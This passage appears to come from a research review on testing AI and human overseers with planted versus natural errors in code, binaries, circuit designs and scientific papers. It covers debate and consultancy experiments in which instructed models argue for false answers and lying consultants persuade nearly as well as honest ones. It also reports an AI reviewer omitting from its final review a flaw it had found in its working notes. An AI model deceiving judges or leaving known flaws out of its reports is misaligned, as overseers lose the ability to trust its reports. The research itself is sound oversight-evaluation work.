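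Two programmers judged each program in Python650, along with one argument that it was correct and another that it was faulty. In 32 cases they disagreed with each other or with the original label, and a university lecturer with a PhD in computer science decided. For 323 of the 648 programs, the programmers found problems in the argument for the right verdict. For example, an argument could be right that a program was faulty but wrong about which line caused the fault.

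### Why it matters which error the overseer names

*FindTheFlaws* scores verdicts with a measure called F1, which treats a correct solution as the thing to detect:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Here *P* is the share of passed solutions that are sound, and *R* is the share of sound solutions that the overseer passes. It scores identification separately, by asking a language model whether the overseer's description of the error matches the expert's. On GPQA Diamond Plus, where half the solutions were flawed, *FindTheFlaws* originally reported these results, with the verdicts converted here into hit and false-alarm rates:

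| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 62% | 0.53 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 0.70 | 65% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 0.70 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 0.69 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 0.58 | 31% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged flawed solutions at one of the highest rates, but it also flagged most of the sound ones and named the right error in only about half of the flawed ones. GPT-4o appears to be as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini by F1, which scores only the verdicts, but it identified far fewer errors than either.

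*FindTheFlaws* argues that identifying the flaw matters because an overseer can reach the right verdict by a shortcut that fails on harder problems. In a debate, for example, a judge might reject a wrong solution because the honest debater found the real flaw, or because that debater made up a more convincing one. Both verdicts are correct, but the second rewards a false claim. Marked errors also help researchers see whether accuracy falls on harder questions because judges are struggling or because debaters are turning to bad arguments.

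The updated version of the study tested newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. These are the identification rates for the best model on each task:

| Task | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Python650, arguments with the wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Python650, arguments with the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |
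| CELS, law | 81.9% | 58.7% (one expert) |
| CELS, Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| CELS, surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |

The last two comparisons involve no humans. The researchers gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, its description still failed to match the specialists' more than a fifth of the time. Some of the remaining misses on this task may therefore be disagreements about where the error begins, and a perfect score may not be possible.

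The human comparisons are also weaker than they look. A single clinician who disagrees with American exam conventions does not show how well the best clinicians would do, and the figure for surgery rests on only 39 flawed sentences. Still, models had clearly become competitive with individual experts on several of these tasks by 2025. On Lojban, every model was well below the expert in the original version of the study, but o3 had closed that gap in the updated version.

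Models and people both did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. For example, someone might argue that `busiest_total` without the `+ 1` is faulty because it adds up too many days. The function is faulty, so a reviewer who already knows this may not check the explanation. Experts also often disagreed about such arguments, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score comes from missed errors and how much from problems with the answer key.

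A dataset can remain useful for testing oversight after the best models have mastered it. Llama 3.3 70B identified 5% of the errors in Adversarial MedQA, compared with 66% for o3-mini. For artificial sandwiching, researchers could use Llama as the weak overseer and a model that scores between these two as the system it judges.

### Plausible wrong answers

A debate over a mathematics problem needs a wrong answer that is worth defending, and most datasets supply only the right one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate the wrong ones for 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model received the question and its correct solution and worked through several steps:

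1. It brainstormed mistakes that somebody could plausibly make.
2. It wrote at least three incorrect solutions.
3. It assessed how plausible each one was and looked for anything that would give it away.
4. It edited the best one and matched its format to the correct solution.

The instructions favoured misunderstandings over arithmetic slips, because some of the debaters had calculators. Suppose Mia read 10 pages today, 4 more than yesterday. Someone who reverses the comparison will conclude that she read 14 pages yesterday instead of 6. Both numbers are plausible, so the judge has to understand the sentence to tell which is right. A negative number of pages would be a useless wrong answer, because the judge could reject it without doing any mathematics. The model also had to remove stylistic differences between the solutions and any wording that revealed the mistake.

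These are sensible ways to remove clues, but a language model both wrote the solutions and judged their plausibility. Its judgment is not evidence that the solutions would fool a person, or even another model.

The benchmark uses these pairs of answers to measure the agent score difference, or how much better honesty pays than lying. The logarithmic version becomes infinite if a probability is zero, so the experiment used squared errors instead. With two options, this comes to

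2(1 − *p*(false))² − 2(1 − *p*(true))².

The maximum is 2. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and several stronger models did the arguing:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored best, but only modestly above the judge alone. When the judge works alone, *p*(false) is 1 − *p*(true), so the formula simplifies to 4*p*(true) − 2. The judge's score of 1.24 therefore means it gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%. The same conversion gives about 85% for debates in which both sides argue at once. The judge could already do most of the mathematics, which left little room for any method to help.

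Judges did far worse with a consultant than with no help. Consultants who could answer the judge's questions were persuasive whichever answer they defended, so lying worked almost as well as telling the truth. This is useful to know before training a model with such a method. But the score depends on models arguing falsely when told to, and a model that was dishonest of its own accord might argue differently. The score also doesn't measure whether the judge noticed the misunderstanding about yesterday's pages, so it can't replace a test of identification.

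### Backdoors in compiled programs

A backdoor is a hidden way into a program that lets an attacker bypass its normal protections. Unlike most bugs, it is put there on purpose, and the program may work perfectly for everyone else. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a public benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find backdoors using only the compiled program, without its source code.

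The researchers took several open-source programs that handle network traffic, such as web servers, and added backdoors by hand. An agent received the compiled program and standard tools for analysing it, including Ghidra, which translates machine code back into more readable code. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and give the address of the function containing it. Other tasks used clean programs, where the correct answer was that there was no backdoor.

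The label thus records where the backdoor is as well as whether there is one, so an agent is unlikely to guess it correctly in a program with hundreds or thousands of functions. A few tasks instead showed the agent three programs and asked which had backdoors, without requiring an address. The researchers expected these tasks to be easier, but they weren't.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, ranks 26 models on 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hit rate, 49%. Gemini's false-alarm rate was 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, had a hit rate of 46% and no false alarms, so it would be the better choice for most purposes. Across the models, Grabowski and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 28% on clean programs.

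A false-alarm rate of zero on so few tasks should not inspire too much confidence. If a model raised no alarm on ten clean programs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%, since most software is safe. If one program in a thousand had a backdoor, Gemini, with its detection and false-alarm rates, would raise about 350 flags for every real backdoor it found.

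In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but decided that this was part of the program's normal operation. It never checked the source of the command, a message that anyone on the network could send. The benchmark rightly counts this as a miss. An evaluator who kept only the final verdict would not know whether the agent had failed to search the right place or had misjudged what it found there, and the agent needs different help in each case.

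Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake on another program. It reported that an ordinary setting let an attacker run commands, and described in detail how the attack would work. The source code, which the researchers could read, checked that the setting was a number and never ran it as a command. Without the source, a human reviewer might have spent hours checking the claim.

The researchers did little to disguise the backdoors, and they think a skilled human analyst could find them relatively easily. They also left out programs written in Go, because the free analysis tools could not handle these programs and the aim was to test the agents rather than the tools. Excluding Go was reasonable for comparing models, but it makes the benchmark easier than checking whatever software arrives. The hit rates therefore probably overstate how often these models, from 2025 and early 2026, would have found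 backdoors that an attacker had tried to hide.

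## Do planted errors behave like natural ones?

Planted errors can help estimate how many natural ones a program still contains. This method is called error seeding. Suppose a tester plants 20 bugs in a program, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them finds 16, along with 40 natural bugs. The reviewer found 80% of the planted bugs. If the same is true of the natural ones, the program had 50 of them and 10 remain. In general,

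natural bugs = natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found).

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the reviewer finds planted and natural bugs equally often. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the natural bugs, half the rate for planted ones, then the program had 100 natural bugs and 60 remain, six times the estimate.

Chance matters less in this example. The reviewer found 16 of 20 planted bugs, so their true hit rate on planted bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would give between 42 and 71 natural bugs. The tester can narrow this range by planting more bugs, but that doesn't make them more realistic. An evaluator who applies a hit rate on planted errors to real work relies on the same assumption.

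A related method, mutation testing, measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many small changes to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the tests catch. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, as `busiest_total` did after the harmless change to its loop, so no test can catch them. According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers have extensively studied whether mutants are valid substitutes for real faults. Even if mutants are valid substitutes for evaluating tests, they may not be for evaluating reviewers, because a reviewer has to notice the error by reading the code, whereas a test runs the program and is unaffected by how the code looks.

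### Natural bugs and mutants in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and natural bugs, using language models as reviewers. The code was in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each model saw a specification and one module, a self-contained part of a design, and had to say whether the module met the specification. It could not run a simulation.

The main test has 114 matched pairs. In 97 of them, the flawed module is a language model's failed attempt to write the design, and in the other 17 an engineer planted the fault by hand. For 42 of the designs with a model-written bug, Mahmud also had a mutant of the same sound module. Twelve models reviewed both versions, which gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug:

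| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all 12 models together | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Missed, leaving out Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| False alarms on sound modules | 22% | 21% |

Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest reviewer and accounts for many of the misses, but the gap remains when it is excluded. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than mutants. The false-alarm rate hardly changed, as expected, because both comparisons used the same sound modules.

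The difference between the hit rates of 94% on natural bugs and 98% on mutants matters for error seeding. The models caught 476 of the 504 natural bugs and missed 28. If Mahmud had known only the number caught and the hit rate on mutants, the formula would have given about 485 natural bugs in total, which implies that the models missed only 9.

Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier because each one changes a single visible token, while a model-written bug sits in code that was generated to look right. For AI oversight, model-written bugs count as natural because nobody asked the model to make them. They may still differ from the mistakes of humans or stronger models.

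The difference is statistically significant across all 12 models combined (*p* < 0.001), but this calculation treats the 504 comparisons as independent. Because every model judged the same 42 designs, one deceptive bug could cause up to 12 misses. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after Mahmud corrected for the number of tests.

Many of the models also flagged so many modules that the kind of bug could make little difference to whether they caught it. On the 114 pairs, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of flawed modules, but false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the flawed modules and 59% of the sound ones. Models often misapplied Verilog's rules, cited requirements that weren't in the specification, or flagged legal constructs as errors.

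Part of the problem was the prompt, which asked for the verdict before the reason. Gemma 4 approved one module and then explained that the module computed the opposite of what the specification required. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The order mattered more than the instruction to reason. In the three models that benefited most, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, while asking for careful reasoning after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point. Mahmud compared natural bugs with mutants only under the original prompt, so the gap between them could be different for reviewers that flag less often.

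### Whether the reviewers found the actual bug

Mahmud also checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct flags in the main test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each explanation named the real defect, and a third model settled disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations the judges marked as false claims and agreed with the judges on 48.

Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The 12 models together had a hit rate of 96% and an identification rate of 90%, compared with 74% and 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both judges favoured explanations from their own company's models, by up to 9 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case, which is a reason not to rely on a single judge.

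A model can correctly flag a faulty module without noticing its bug. In one case, the specification required every change of state to happen on a clock signal, but the module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 flagged the module because they objected to a legal piece of syntax, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the syntax but also overlooked the reset. A score based only on verdicts counts the two GPT models as having caught the bug and Gemini as having missed it.

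The check did not include the mutants, so it can't show whether reviewers are also better at explaining mutants, or whether some of their extra hits on mutants were luck.

### Six bugs that were not bugs

The main test originally had 120 pairs. While inspecting modules that had failed their tests only slightly, Mahmud found six with the same logic as the sound version. They failed because of how the simulator handled timing delays or circuit startup. All 12 models judged one of these modules correct, which counted as 12 misses under the answer key.

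These six pairs produced 59 of the 118 misses in the original test. Without them, the miss rate fell from 8.2% to 4.3%. They had also made reviewers appear to have a blind spot for natural bugs from a model with additional training. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of these ten bugs, but three of the ten were simulator artefacts. After Mahmud removed those three, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of the other seven.

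Something mislabelled as a natural error can look like an especially subtle one. This is less of a problem with planted errors, because the evaluator knows what changed and can check its effect. With a natural failure, somebody has to work out why the test failed and whether the test was right. A study that finds natural errors harder to catch therefore has to show that they really are errors. Mahmud had already excluded the six artefacts from the comparison with mutants.

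One module is probably still mislabeled as sound. All 12 models rejected it, and Mahmud concluded that it did not match its specification.

### A much larger gap in code review

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) reported a much larger difference. They tested five models on 100 samples with planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from well-known open-source projects. They scored the models with F1, which here combines the share of a model's comments that match a recorded problem with the share of recorded problems the model finds. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

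Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with planted bugs may overstate ability by a factor of up to 12. But their two sets differ in much more than where the bugs came from:

| | Planted | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the code | 8 templates | 8 large open-source projects |
| Median length of the change | 5 lines | 117 lines |
| Longest change | 40 lines | 562 lines |
| Recorded problems | The inserted bug | Every place that the fix removed or changed |
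| Human check of the labels | Not needed, since the bug was inserted | None |

Kumar and colleagues identify length as the main predictor of the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of at least 0.657 on changes of up to 50 lines and at most 0.070 on longer ones. But all the planted bugs were in changes of 40 lines or fewer, and 48 of the 50 real changes were longer than 50 lines, so we can't tell from these data whether the drop was caused by length or by whether the bugs were planted.

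The labels are an even bigger problem. A bug fix often includes tidying and other unrelated edits, and the automatic procedure could record each one as a bug to find. If each planted sample had one recorded problem, the totals imply between four and five per real change. Haiku averaged two comments per real change, so even if every comment had been right, its F1 would have been only about 0.6.

It is also unclear what the models reviewed. Kumar and colleagues collected changes that fixed bugs but don't describe reversing them. If the models saw each change as its developer submitted it, they were looking for a bug that the change had removed.

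A second test with better labels found a much smaller gap between planted and real bugs. On the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real changes and 136 comments selected by people, Haiku scored 0.364. This is less than half its score on planted bugs but more than five times its score on the first set of real ones. The projects and the judge were also different, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the labels. Still, the result makes the twelvefold figure a poor estimate of how much harder natural bugs are than planted ones.

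### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

Other researchers have compared kinds of bug by how often AI agents can fix them. Fixing a bug differs from finding one because the agent knows there is a bug and usually gets a description of what goes wrong. The missing `+ 1` in `busiest_total` is easy to overlook, but trivial to fix once someone reports that the last few days don't count. Repair rates can still show how a bug's origin affects its difficulty.

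Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, had an AI agent create bugs in two ways. In one, they told the agent to introduce a subtle bug. In the other, they asked it to add a feature without harming anything that already worked, and kept the result if an existing test failed. They then measured how often three models repaired these bugs and two older collections:

| How the bugs arose | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Average patch length |
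|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing people's changes to the code | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% | 353 tokens |
| Rules and model rewrites (SWE-smith) | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 598 tokens |
| An agent asked for a bug | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% | 435 tokens |
| An agent adding a feature | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% | 4,376 tokens |

The accidental bugs were harder than the deliberate ones for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but easier for GPT-4o. GPT-5 fixed the deliberate bugs about as often as bugs made by undoing people's changes, while the other two models fixed the deliberate ones less often.

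The patches for the accidental bugs were ten times as long as those for the deliberate bugs and changed an average of 4.2 files instead of 1.3, so an agent had much more code to search. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the accidental bugs were hard because nobody intended them or because they were part of large changes. Their patches were also much longer than those for human bugs, which were made by undoing people's changes and averaged only 353 tokens.

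The accidental bugs, however, were closer to human ones in type. Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs and found that the accidental ones had a spread of types similar to that in two collections of human-made bugs. Most of the deliberate bugs involved a program losing track of its stored data or changing an object that another part of the program also used. This is unsurprising, because the agent's instructions had suggested bugs of this kind. An evaluator who gives examples of good planted errors may get many variations on those examples.

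Sonwane and colleagues also tested how useful the bugs were for training. They took a model that had already learned from other bugs and trained it on successful repairs of the new ones. Its success rate on real software problems rose from 49.9% to 51.9% with accidental bugs and stayed at 49.9% with deliberate ones. This suggests that the accidental bugs had more in common with real ones, but the gain is small, and the same training lowered a smaller model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

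In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison in which size matters less, creating deliberate and unintended bugs in the same parts of the same files. For the deliberate bugs, they asked a model to modify the code so that it contained a bug. For the unintended ones, they hid the code and asked the model to write it again, then used the mistakes it made. They tested three models making the bugs with four agents fixing them, and the agents fixed the unintended bugs less often in 11 of the 12 combinations. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the bugs, for example, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 36% of the deliberate ones and 25% of the unintended ones.

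This is better evidence that intention matters, although a rewritten function may still contain more changed lines than a modified one. It may also differ from the original in an unspecified detail, so an agent could fail the test even if it understood the code.

The accidental method has its own drawbacks for an evaluator. A failed test shows that something is wrong somewhere in a patch of 4,376 tokens, but somebody has to find the error before the evaluator can score identification. The test may also be out of date, if the new feature reasonably changed the behaviour it checks. The evaluator can't choose which errors arise or how many, and Sonwane and colleagues expect that the supply of errors may shrink as models get better at adding features without breaking anything.

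Deliberate planting works best when the evaluator needs to know exactly what is wrong and wants matched pairs that differ only in the error. To estimate how often an overseer will miss errors in ordinary AI work, it is better to collect the failures of a model that was trying to do the task properly, as Mahmud did.

### Planted bugs that are harder than natural ones

Chen and colleagues also tried to make planted bugs more realistic by learning from real fixes. They reversed 13,407 fixes from 688 projects, so that each showed how to turn correct code into faulty code, and trained a small model on these examples. In a second version, called SWE-at-Scale+, the model wrote a description of the change and another model carried it out without being told that it was creating a bug.

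The researchers planted bugs in the same files that real problems had affected in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of problems reported by users of open-source software. They also compared the results with DeepSWE, a set of tasks designed by human experts. Four agents tried to solve the tasks:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
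| SWE-bench Verified | 92% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSWE | 54% | 24% | 63% | 59% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33% | 17% | 35% | 37% |

Every agent solved far fewer of the planted tasks than of the natural ones, even though the files were the same. This is strong evidence that planted bugs are not always easy to fix, but part of the difference probably has other causes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* warns that models may have seen public problems of this kind, and their solutions, during training. The planted bugs have no published solutions that a model could have memorized.

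The natural tasks had also been through a form of label repair, in which engineers checked that each problem in SWE-bench Verified could be solved from its description. A language model wrote the descriptions of the planted bugs, and Chen and colleagues required that each bug break a test and not be trivial. A task could meet both requirements and still leave out something the agent needed to know, so some of the planted bugs' apparent difficulty may come from incomplete descriptions.

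Chen and colleagues asked three software engineers to compare planted bugs with real ones from the same code and choose which they would be more likely to meet in practice. A majority of the engineers chose the planted bug in 56% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61% for SWE-at-Scale+. If the engineers could recognise real bugs, they would have chosen the planted ones less than half the time. Their choices show that the planted bugs were plausible, but not that they were natural, since the real bugs were the ones that had actually happened.

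### Whether experts can tell the difference

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested whether experts could tell planted bugs from natural ones. Its researchers had language models plant bugs in correct programs, and kept a bug only if it made the program fail its tests. They then mixed 100 of these programs with 100 from another collection, DebugBench, matched for subject and number of bugs. Judges with more than five years of Python experience read each program and its task description, then guessed whether the bug had occurred naturally or a language model had planted it.

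The expert judges correctly distinguished planted bugs from natural ones 55% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 62%), which is not significantly better than guessing.

The "natural" bugs may not have been natural. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* itself describes DebugBench as a synthetic collection validated by people. If so, the judges were comparing two sets of artificial bugs, and their failure to tell them apart would be weak evidence about natural ones.

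Even with a sound comparison group, the result wouldn't show whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, because these judges already knew that every program had a bug and only had to guess its origin. Two bugs can look equally natural to someone who knows they are there, even if one is much easier to overlook. A mutant can also be obviously artificial but hard to spot in a long program. To find out whether planted errors can stand in for natural ones, the evaluator has to compare hit rates for the two kinds.

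### What makes an error easy to catch

Some planted bugs are much easier to fix than others. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* first tried the kind of simple changes used in mutation testing, but leading models repaired at least 90% of the programs. When language models planted the bugs instead, nine models repaired between 67% and 85% of the programs in the full collection. Some of these programs contained up to four bugs, which explains part of the difference.

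The fix rate also depended on which model had planted the bugs. The tested models fixed 83% of the bugs planted by GPT-5.1-Codex but only 68% of those planted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these bugs were artificial, so an evaluator could change a hit rate considerably just by choosing a different model to plant the errors.

The simplest changes may be easy to catch because something on the page looks wrong. In Mahmud's full set of 50 mutants, the 12 models made 132 judgements on modules where "and" had become "or", or the reverse, and missed none. They missed 6 of 120 judgements when the two outcomes of a condition had been swapped. This swap keeps the original words and only changes their order, so the reviewer has to work out which outcome belongs where. But six misses are too few to be confident about the reason.

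The amount of surrounding code probably matters too. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models did worse on longer programs by every measure, including the share of bugs they fixed. This fits the low scores on long changes that Kumar and colleagues reported. The researchers planted all the bugs in the benchmark, so a difference between planted and natural bugs can't explain its result, though the longer programs may have contained harder bugs. The content of the surrounding work can also matter, as misleading signs of agreement did in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues.

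Some planted errors are hard because the item doesn't contain enough information to recognise them. Kumar and colleagues planted code that fetches database records one at a time instead of all together, and code that fetches them without a limit. Four of the five models found no performance problems, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. Whether such code is a problem depends on how much data the program will handle, which a few changed lines don't show. Dropping these bugs because nobody found them would be over-cleaning, unless a reviewer with access to the whole project also couldn't tell whether they were problems.

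Simple mutation tools also produce a limited range of errors. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* lists 23 common types of programming defect and finds that the standard changes made by two popular tools cover only 10. The tools are good at shifting a boundary by one or reversing a condition, but they do not normally produce a missing check or code that relies on a feature removed from a newer version of a library.

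Finally, the difficulty of natural errors depends on how they were found. In the CriticGPT study, raters had already noticed the natural bugs, so these were relatively easy to spot. In Mahmud's study, a simulator had found the natural bugs by running the code, so they included some that a reader would have missed. Errors collected from reviewers' comments are likely to be easier to spot than errors collected from failed tests. Neither source includes errors that both people and tests have missed.

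An evaluator can reduce the risk by matching planted errors to natural ones in type, size and surrounding code, then testing the same overseers on a small set of natural errors found by tests. The comparison would reveal a large difference in hit rates, but not a modest one. If an overseer catches half of 40 natural errors, the standard error of the hit rate is 8 percentage points. A hit rate of 60% on planted errors would then be consistent with natural errors being equally hard to find or much harder.

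## Errors planted in papers, data and research records

Evaluators can plant errors in a scientific paper, even though they can't run it to see whether it works, as they can with a program. Medical journals tested their reviewers this way long before AI could review papers.

In 1998, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a paper describing a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*). The same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*). In 2008, Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers and three altered papers (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*). Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep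 calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review.

| Study | Reviews | Major errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 |

Experts working alone therefore found between a quarter and a third of the major errors. A reviewer who lists few errors may still reject a bad paper, because someone who has seen one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased. But fewer than 40% of the other reviewers noticed this. In Baxt and colleagues' study, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

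Godlee and colleagues included a group who didn't know they were in a study, and found no significant differences between groups. Schroter and colleagues found that short training courses had only a slight effect, and Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

This is a problem for sandwiching, which relies on experts to score the result. An expert who reads a paper once, as reviewers usually do, would miss most of the errors an answer key should contain. Adding experts helps less than it would if they found errors independently, because real reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous ones. Three independent reviewers who each had a 29% chance of finding each error would together find 64% of them.

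### Planting errors for AI reviewers

AI systems now review papers in large numbers, and researchers test them in much the same way. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and had language models plant 357 errors in them. There were four types of error, each at three levels of severity. These are examples of the lowest and highest levels:

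| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value | The cited paper's conclusion reversed |
| Numbers | A second decimal that differs between abstract and text | Percentages that add up to more than 100% |
| Mathematics | A wrong sign on a minor term | An equation with impossible units |
| General | A typing error | An abstract that contradicts the paper |

The researchers made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors per copy, to avoid putting an unnatural number of errors in one text. They also gave the reviewers an unaltered copy to measure false alarms.

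The choice of model made the largest difference. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's hit rate to 37.3% but GPT-5.5's only to 61.3%, so measuring their effect on one model would have revealed little about their effect on the other.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors. It combines several models and checks their claims with other software. Its advantage was clearest on citations, because it has to download and read the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have learned the literature better.

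Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, but these were harder to measure than hit rates, because a paper without planted errors may still contain real ones. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly selected AI papers. People confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper, but considered only 86 substantive. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore had to check whether each clear criticism of an unaltered copy was correct before they could call it a false alarm. For mathematics, they did this with Skepthical's own checking software, which might share Skepthical's mistakes.

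In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version of the test was so easy that it could not separate the models. To make it harder, Litvak deleted information as well as altering it. For example, one paper lost the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome. On the final version, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors and the weakest system found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

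GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find those 71 errors. More than 400 of the comments matched nothing in the answer key, and nobody checked how many of those were right. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments, so part of their lead may come from commenting more, as with CriticGPT.

Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify all 100 by hand. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a similar test with papers from eight fields, in which the researchers examined a sample of 40 errors to confirm that they were genuine. A reader can catch some of these errors by looking at a single equation. According to Litvak, the best system in that test found 71.6% of the errors.

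Hit rates were much lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), a test on 115 papers that each had one planted flaw in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system, which used a much smaller model than the leading systems in the other studies, scored hits on only 27% of the flaws. A hit counted only if the system's final review listed the flaw as a weakness, and sometimes the system had identified the flaw in its working notes but left it out of the review. In those cases it needed to get better at reporting errors, but an evaluator who saw only the reviews would have tried to make it better at finding them.

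### Why scientific errors are hard to label

Litvak's deletions were hard to label as well as to find. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients a headache drug and another 100 a placebo. Ten patients on the drug drop out. Fifty-four of the other 90 improve, compared with 45 of the 100 on the placebo.

If the researchers leave out the ten dropouts, 60% of patients improved on the drug and 45% on the placebo, a statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.04). If they count the dropouts as not improved, the drug's figure falls to 54% and the difference is no longer significant (*p* ≈ 0.20). Statisticians usually prefer to count everyone, but leaving out patients who moved away might be defensible. If an evaluator plants the exclusion of dropouts as an error, some experts will say it isn't one.

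If the evaluator deletes the sentence that mentions the dropouts, the paper reads like a sound trial that gave the drug to 90 people. No sentence in it is false, so a reviewer can only ask whether anybody dropped out. A reviewer who asks this about every trial would get credit without having noticed anything, so the test also needs sound papers in which nobody dropped out and the text doesn't say so.

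One of the seven deletions that every system missed raises the same difficulty. Litvak removed the details of the researchers' advance plan for the study and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but an honest paper may also lack such a statement, so its absence does not prove that anything is wrong.

A reviewer may notice an error but leave it out of the report because it doesn't change the conclusion. For example, if 44 patients improved on the placebo according to the text and 45 according to the table, one of the numbers must be wrong, so the label is certain. But a reviewer might decide that the mismatch isn't worth mentioning. The subtle general errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test included typing errors, so some of the recorded misses may have been sensible decisions not to report them. An evaluator can allow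 for this by recording separately whether a statement is wrong and whether correcting it would change the conclusion.

### Errors that authors have confirmed

Researchers can collect papers with known errors instead of planting new ones. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this to build the SPOT benchmark, described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They started with papers withdrawn by their authors from a preprint archive and papers criticised on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. They kept an error only if the comment gave its exact location, a reader could see it without outside material, and the paper's authors had acknowledged it. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

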